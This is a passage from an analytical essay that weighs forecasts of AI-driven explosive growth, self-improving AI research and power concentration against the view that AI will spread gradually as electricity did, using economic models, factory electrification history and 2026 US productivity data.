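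They estimate its growth from trends in early 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell 500-fold in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. A company could therefore run ten times as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips each year, and the stock of chips for running models was itself growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year. This leaves out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which might raise the figure to 75.

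MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research. They get that ratio by dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. Counting doublings per year instead gives a ratio of about 80 to 1, which is still very large.

Such growth hardly matters while the base is small, as with early steam power. It starts to matter at what the two call parity, when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. The decade of rapid progress they forecast would begin soon afterwards. They think parity is likely within two decades, but the date is very uncertain. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers saw an even chance of AI automating all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations, the same researchers put the date for an even chance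 at 2116.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two cases for the decade after parity. In the conservative case, a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from getting larger, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. In the aggressive case, training runs can still get larger, and AI does speed up its own improvement. The table gives growth per year, with the ten-year total in brackets.

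| | Early 2025 | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | none | 2-fold (1,000) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 2.5-fold (10,000) | 5-fold (10 million) |
| Compute for running models | 2.5-fold | 2-fold (1,000) | 2.5-fold (10,000) |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | 5-fold (10 million) | 25-fold (100 trillion) |
| Human researchers | 4 per cent | 4 per cent | 4 per cent |

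Their text elsewhere gives ten billion for the conservative total, but the rates multiply to ten million.

One conversion in these figures is doubtful. The table assumes that doubling training efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies. But a footnote describes a well-known result on model size which implies that doubling the number of copies would take a fourfold gain in training efficiency. In the conservative case, that would cut the total from ten million to 100,000, though the paper's conclusion would still hold.

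### From research effort to technology

More research does not bring proportionally more technology. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and when many of them work at once they duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

Ȧ/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so ten times as many researchers produce ideas only 5.6 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, so each doubling of A makes further progress about five times harder. Both values come from a study of the American economy from 1930 to 2015.

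To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Over ten years, that is a 600-fold increase, or roughly one doubling a year. In the conservative case, research effort increases ten-million-fold. By the same calculation, this would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the normal pace.

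The conservative case leaves out any self-improvement by AI, so this result does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It does depend on counting AI systems as researchers in S, which is correct only if they can do practically everything researchers do.

### AI that improves AI

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would help build the next. This could happen quickly, because a company can put new software to work almost at once. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the compute that one leading company already owns could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, wrote the paper with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic,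 among others.

Most loops of this kind die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that saved researchers many trips to the library. Some of those researchers were designing the next photocopier at Xerox, so the machine helped improve its successor, but the effect faded almost immediately. A loop speeds up only if each round of improvement contributes more than the next round requires.

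Chan and colleagues express this condition as a number, r, the return to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

Compute is the most likely obstacle, because researchers need it to test their ideas and better software does not create more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. Labour replaced compute easily in their first model but hardly at all in their second, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI systems. Which result applies depends on whether small experiments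 can show what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, as Chan and colleagues point out, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate reliably.

Time is another constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this as an objection to the simple model of the loop, in which doubling the number of researchers always helps. Developers can avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

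The people who make the argument are unsure about the software loop. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, gives the loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration unaided. It puts the chance at 65 per cent for a loop through better chip designs and 80 per cent for one through more chip factories, though both would be slower. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

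Cunningham and colleagues also describe an explosion that might barely affect the wider economy. AI learns fastest on tasks where it can easily check its own answers, such as making a program run faster. It might get better at these tasks quickly, and so at improving its own algorithms, without getting better at the same rate at the things most customers pay for.

### Factories that build factories

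MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production expands by copying itself. Machines have replaced workers for centuries, but a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI could control robots that did nearly all skilled manual work, robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power plants and chip factories they need. In their simple example, if automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years and owners used three-quarters of them for this, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years.

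*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) derives a faster rate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder calculates how fast that network could expand if it also manufactured its own workers. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, since extra factories would have no one to staff them. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything, and even if it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months.

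He assumes only that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive price, with no new inventions and no self-improving AI. He thinks current systems are not close to doing this. The incentive to build robots would be strong, because a $30,000 robot that works day and night and replaces labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. Growth would still start slowly, because few such robots exist. In his simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

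A shortage of raw materials seems unlikely to stop this growth. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out, but Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would still double in about two years.

The case is weakest on robotics. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run a machine, and that remote-controlled arms have done skilled work since the 1940s. But his tables record what industries bought when people ran them, so they are not evidence that robots could do all the repairs and improvising that those people did. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", though improving rapidly.

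In their review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. They are less sure that automating research alone would have this effect. The case for a larger break than industrialisation can therefore rest on automating either production or research. The economic argument is stronger for production, but it depends on machines that do not yet exist.

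### Has growth already sped up twice?

Another argument for a large break uses only the historical record. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial age. The economist Robin Hanson treats these as successive modes of growth, each far faster than the one before. If a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor to the first two, the economy would double in weeks or months. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, instead fits a single curve on which growth accelerates as the economy gets larger.

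Two transitions are too few to show when a third is due or how large it would be, even if both had the same cause. They also had little in common. People took up farming independently in several regions over thousands of years, while industry spread from one country in under two centuries. The figures for early periods are also largely guesses.

Growth has not risen steadily in better-documented times either, as England's false start in the late seventeenth century shows. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without permanently raising the growth rate.

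Defenders of the argument reply by proposing a mechanism for faster growth. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more chips and use them to run more AI researchers. A mechanism is a much better argument than a historical pattern alone, but this one still depends on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that AI can replace researchers. History does show that the pace of growth can change by a very large factor, so a forecast is not absurd merely because it departs from the last 150 years.

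### Laboratories and weak links

Research takes more than thought, because someone has to build the equipment and a drug trial has to last as long as the drug takes to work. Adding more AI researchers without adding laboratories would help less and less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but think it would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. With so much thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment with extreme care, reanalyse old data and replace many experiments with simulations. An AI system could also work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. Overall progress is an average across fields, so advances in mathematics, computer science and similar fields might be enough to bring it to a century's worth even if medicine made no progress.

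The last of these replies is the weakest. A century's progress in mathematics without new medicines would be very different from the years from 1925 to 2025. An industry that improves quickly also often shrinks as a share of the economy, because its products get cheap and people want only so much of them. Farming makes up less than 1 per cent of US output, even after huge gains in productivity.

The other replies depend on how thought and equipment combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other, and they conclude that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort would be enough. Their conservative case and the reduced total of 100,000 are both well above that. But in a footnote they try an equation in which each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, because the work that can be done in parallel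 runs out. A ten-million-fold increase then brings growth to 19.6 per cent a year. They need about 15, but the 19.6 doesn't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they write that at that point the case "no longer seems clear".

The economist Charles Jones takes the objection further. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can do the calculation instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. In their model, output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of many tasks, all of them essential:

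Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With ten equal tasks and σ at one half, if machines make nine of the tasks unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises only tenfold, because the tenth task still limits it.

Jones and Tonetti use this model to simulate future growth. If automation follows its broad historical pattern, growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti compiled its record of which tasks machines took over, and when, by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

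Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a far earlier date. They simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if tasks are automated fast enough. The two sides therefore agree that growth would explode if machines did nearly everything, but disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks those will be.

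*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that let a company run more AI researchers from gains that let AI do tasks only humans could do before. AI progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of gain continue. Making AI cheaper is therefore not enough, because even a billion copies of a system that cannot choose a good research question would still need a person to choose one.

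Binder answers the milder form of the objection well. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He underrates how hard it is to retrain an accountant as an electrician. Still, world output per person rose a little over 30-fold between 1800 and 2000, by DeLong's figures, so even an economy that still needed people for some tasks could go through a change not far short of industrialisation.

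Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira conclude that explosive growth, which they define as 30 per cent a year or more, is not imminent. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that the paper's model covers only AI that cannot replace human researchers. The objection is fair. The dispute is over two assumptions behind the forecast of a century of progress in a decade: that AI will do nearly all the tasks in research, and that plentiful thought can largely make up for scarce experiments. The exact growth rates matter much less, because even the conservative case far exceeds what the forecast requires.

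### Why power would move as well

An employer today can hire people's labour but cannot own it. Workers can resign, strike, refuse an order or talk to a journalist. With AI, cognitive work would become a kind of capital, because a company that owns a model and the chips to run it owns the labour outright and can get more of it by buying more chips.

According to 80,000 Hours, AI could concentrate power by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital, and in extreme scenarios wages could collapse. Small groups could also take on projects that now require huge organisations. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce. The gain in power would go mainly to whoever had the best AI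 systems, which companies sometimes use internally without releasing them.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. Binder writes that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. Rulers funded by oil revenue can ignore their people, and he fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even dictators now rely on supporters who might desert them, while an automated army or police force could be built to obey. This affects whether a regime could make itself permanent.

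Between countries, timing matters most. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival will produce four times as much. The ratio stays at four while both grow at that rate, but it rises if the growth rate keeps rising, even when both countries follow the same path.

80,000 Hours lists several reasons to expect power to stay more evenly spread. The intelligence explosion might stall, which would let rivals catch up. Competition might make strong models available to everyone, and voters and officials might act in time to share the gains. Most people who are powerful today would also lose if one small group took control, so they have reason to resist.

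The argument about power requires weaker assumptions than the argument about growth. A ruler can do without clerks and soldiers as soon as AI does those jobs reliably, even if drug trials still take years and the economy grows at 3 per cent. Jones makes a related point about risk, that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, because breaking one essential link is enough to do great damage. But weak links also give some protection to the people who still work in them, because those people can refuse to work as long as production or government needs tasks that only humans can do.

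## The case that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI could become very capable very quickly and still change society slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. In Jones's model, the tasks that machines cannot do limit growth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect long delays even for tasks that machines can do, because people must first build products around the new ability, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They think the large economic effects will take decades.

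Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which would make it transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition. He and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject treating it as something like a separate species that will act on its own. They offer the essay as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They say the prediction is their median outcome, but they don't attach a probability to it.

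Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they try to predict. They write that someone at the start of the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. In his keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a discontinuity, probably within two decades.

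### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. Their September 2025 article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, splits adoption into two steps, in which individuals learn to use a tool and then organisations and laws adapt to it. This last step takes longest and is a large part of diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use.

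Legal work is a good example. A model may pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan said in a World Bank presentation of the essay, lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A company has to turn the model into a product that finds the relevant cases without inventing any. Lawyers then have to learn which tasks they can trust it with. Their firms must decide who checks its work and how to charge for a job that used to take a week, and courts may have to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

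Each step takes time for different reasons. Researchers tend to concentrate on the same few ideas, which can slow the invention of methods. Products lag behind methods because a system that usually works may still fail too often to be useful. Where failure is dangerous, developers have to release a product in stages and learn from how it performs. Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades. Users are also slow to adopt new capabilities. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Institutions can be slower still. Air traffic control depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

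The guide adds a reason AI might disappoint even after people adopt it. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps that a computer can speed up, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In law and scientific research, competition can also offset the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times as fast, they may file more of them.

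This account does not require AI progress to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when their essay became more popular after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them either. This position is consistent, but it means benchmark results can hardly test the theory, and the evidence has to come from how people use AI. In his World Bank presentation, Narayanan pointed to radiology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it seems to consist of.

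### Why factories gained little from their first electric motors

The main historical case is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his figures for 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, when 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines.

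Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes what manufacturers had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling for the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore stood in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and production stopped if the engine broke down.

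Manufacturers began by replacing only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This let the mill use power from a dam upriver but did not change the work on the factory floor. Replacing the engine could not have cut costs much, because fuel generally made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of a product's cost.

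The next arrangement, group drive, gave each department a short shaft with its own motor. Managers could now shut down one department while the others ran, and they typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. They could also build factories in new shapes. The Keating Wheel Company's plant of 1897 had six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward with belts.

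Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, removed the shafts. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. Machines that share a motor rarely all need full power at once, so separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor. But manufacturers could now place machines in the order of the work, which cut the time spent moving materials around. Without shafts hanging from the ceiling, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and buildings could be lighter. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

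Productivity in manufacturing as a whole did not surge until the 1920s. The table combines Devine's figures with the electric share for 1919 from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
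| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electricity drove half of factory machinery, but output per hour had grown only 12 per cent in the previous ten years. It grew 72 per cent in the next ten. David and Wright find the same break in total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions cannot explain the change. It came about forty years after manufacturers first used electric motors.

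David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper after about 1914. But they think technology is only part of the explanation. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s the hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. The investment climate was also good, so firms could afford new plants.

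Forty years is therefore a poor timetable for AI. A different immigration law or a worse decade for investment might have changed when the surge came, and David describes such transitions in *Computer and Dynamo* as contingent and path-dependent. The order of events is a better guide. Owners first substituted the new technology for the old one, and the large gains came when they reorganised production around it.

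### Adoption as people experience it

Something similar may be happening with AI in manufacturing. McElheran and colleagues (2025) find early losses among firms that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021, though the losses varied widely with a firm's age, strategy and practices. Larger firms have led adoption. They can spread the cost over more output and often have better supporting systems, but they find it harder to change than newer firms.

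Lee Vinsel studies how people take up technologies. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November, Vinsel (2026) argues that individuals' adoption of generative AI has so far been "totally normal, and boring even". Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, he describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype persuades some people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to explain. People stop using a tool that does not help them, whatever the advertising promised. Vinsel is not sceptical of the tools themselves, and says historians already know that AI is useful for their research.

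Vinsel's argument is a good corrective to forecasts that assume everyone starts using a model as soon as it is released. It works best for people who can choose whether to use a tool. Vinsel acknowledges that employees often cannot, and says that in those cases the real adopters are their managers. That matters for power, because one manager's decision can change the work of thousands of people who have learned nothing about the system. Some of the people AI affects most, such as benefits claimants whose cases it assesses, never adopt it at all.

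### More time, and a different danger

If AI spreads gradually, owning the best model does not give anyone control of the economy. Hospitals, employers and regulators decide whether to use AI and on what terms, and the guide treats these decisions as chances to shape AI's effects. Rivals have time to copy a successful product, and legislators can respond to harms that have already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and they think supervising it will become a growing part of most jobs.

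Even if AI spreads slowly, institutions may not use the time well. Institutions like those that have failed for decades to modernise air traffic control would have to write and enforce the rules for AI. During electrification, David and Wright report, power companies largely escaped regulation by town governments, and investors' money flowed into holding companies that ran whole regional networks. This helped make electricity cheap, but it also concentrated control over supply while factories were still adapting.

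Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause the same kinds of harm as earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. In one of his World Bank slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism" instead of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Much of what Leo XIV fears is compatible with this view, since employers can use ordinary software to watch workers or hold down their pay.

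Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with many AI safety researchers about emergency measures. Some people who fear superintelligence want governments to prevent most people from getting the most dangerous capabilities. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, for example, proposes treating AI chips more like uranium, with close tracking and federal powers to shut down illicit distribution. Narayanan objects that many such defences require companies and governments to concentrate power, and that they leave society less able to recover when something goes wrong.

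Kapoor and Narayanan develop the objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly. But he thinks its risks, some unknown even to its developers, justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people not responsible for them, and bypasses normal law-making.

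They expect such measures to escalate. Controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would therefore have to license the release of models, restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and perhaps control what researchers publish. The next powerful technology would prompt calls for the same controls, and the government's new powers would become permanent. Abbott's warning that large firms cope best with complicated rules applies here too, since a licence would protect the companies that already had one.

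The authors find both reassurance and a warning in American history. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Emergency controls can therefore be temporary. But the authors also recall that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance, an expansion that Americans came to accept.

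Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, and hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding flaws in their software. For years there have been free programs that find such flaws far faster than any person, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every control. They regard limits on chip exports as modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

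Their argument depends heavily on how long a restriction would work. A lasting increase in state power would be hard to justify if it delayed the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months. If the most dangerous systems came to need rare chips in enormous numbers, controls would work better, but whoever ran the controls would also hold more power. Relying on resilience is risky too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early computer worms and viruses completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Society recovered, but it could not so easily absorb a similar period with engineered diseases, even though an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience takes.

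### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

One serious objection to the comparison with electricity is that an AI company can deliver a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, without replacing any buildings. Some manufacturers already knew in 1901 what separate motors could do, but David and Wright blame much of the delay in electrification on old plants that were too good to scrap. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that access to a tool is one step among many, and that removing the wait for it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They think AI feels much faster than the early internet because people must now decide about each new use right away, whereas in the 1990s high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the idea.

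The reply is right that habits, contracts and laws take time to change, but it probably underrates newcomers. In the 1890s, some of the firms that gained most from electricity were building new factories anyway. A new accounting or software firm needs far less capital than a factory did, so it can organise itself around AI from the first day and take customers from older firms that have not adapted. Newcomers will matter less in fields where licences or long-standing trust protect the older firms.

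Electric motors also could not redesign the factories around them, so that work fell to engineers, who took decades to see what was possible. AI may be able to study how a company works, write the software that connects its systems, and train its staff. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle, people turned to brain work, and that it is unclear what they would turn to if machines took over that too. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. A microscope helps people make further discoveries, and if AI does the same, the history of the dynamo may be a poor guide to it.

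Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A hospital, for example, does not stop being liable because its software got better. AI companies seem to have found this too. According to the guide, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its systems. But many of these obstacles are human decisions, and a much more reliable system would give people reason to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted somewhat on self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, but admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In 2026 Narayanan told his audience to take it seriously, though he still said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

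He may be right about work, but power can change hands while most people keep their jobs. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes how the leading American AI companies have begun to automate their own research, and predicts that the effective workforce of each will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Such a company can reorganise itself without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point about misuse, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The same is true, to a degree, of an intelligence agency or police force whose commander can order it to use an AI system.

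Part of their reply still applies to the companies. A firm with a very capable internal model has to turn it into products, and customers, rivals and regulators can all slow the firm down. A government faces fewer of these checks when it uses AI on its own citizens, because they cannot switch to a competitor. The relevant checks on a government are courts, elections and officials who are willing to refuse an order.

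## How large and how fast the economic change has been so far

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economic data can test parts of all three views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capable AI to bring modest gains until firms reorganise around it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to take off only after AI contributes as much to research as people do. Ordinary growth in 2026 would be consistent with both views. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, an early sign of the take-off would be faster research inside the AI companies. Leo XIV gave no growth forecast, but he wrote that wages were already falling for a large part of the workforce in many sectors.

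### American growth beside Britain's

The United States is the best place to look for an early effect, because about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau first estimated 3.6 per cent, so a single quarter's figure deserves some caution. Productivity growth was 2.4 per cent over the whole year and has averaged 2.3 per cent since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

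That is about three times as fast as output per worker grew in Britain between 1780 and 1860. But rich economies have grown faster than early industrial Britain for most of the past century, so it is more useful to compare how much growth sped up. The table shows growth in per cent a year, and the last row is a forecast.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 1822 | Output per person | 0.27 | 1.03 |
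| American factories, from 1919 | Total factor productivity | under 1 | over 5 |
| United States, from the end of 2019 | Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade | Total factor productivity | 1.25 | about 13 |

The recent American rise of 0.8 percentage points is almost the same as Britain's 0.76, but the similarity means little. Britain's growth had never been so high for so long, whereas the United States has only returned to about its average since 1947 of 2.2 per cent. The years from 2007 to 2019 also included a financial crisis and a slow recovery. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain its start.

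The pattern across sectors is consistent with AI helping office work first. Output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year in manufacturing but rose by 5 per cent in non-financial corporations as a whole. Workers have gained less than their employers. Hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, and the share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the bureau's series began in 1947. This looks a little like Engels' pause, but the American labour share began falling well before companies used generative AI.

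Explosive growth has clearly not begun. Growth of 2.4 per cent is far below 13 per cent, and further still below the 30 per cent that some economists use as a threshold. Low growth now doesn't mean that AI's eventual effect will be small, because steam's contribution before 1830 was far too small to detect in national statistics, had any existed. Kishtainy expects AI's effect to arrive sooner than steam's did, since the gains from computers came unusually fast, but he judged it modest as of December 2025. He also cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that most of the conditions for runaway growth were far from being met.

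### Fast adoption, slower change

AI has reached users much faster than electric lighting, which took about twenty years to reach 3 per cent of American homes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey by other researchers in which 46 per cent of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has since more than doubled in Epoch AI's data, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

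AI equipment is also spreading much faster than steam power did. Bogaart and colleagues found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. British steam power took about 18 years to grow by that much in the early nineteenth century. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed the same 2.5-fold annual rate for AI in their forecast, which has been accurate on this point so far.

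Chips and users, however, are only inputs to growth. The survey counts both people who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email and people whose whole jobs have changed, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that access to a tool is only one step in its diffusion. Estimating growth from adoption requires knowing how much work AI affects and how much it saves.

### The task-based estimate

Economists have a simple formula for this:

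productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

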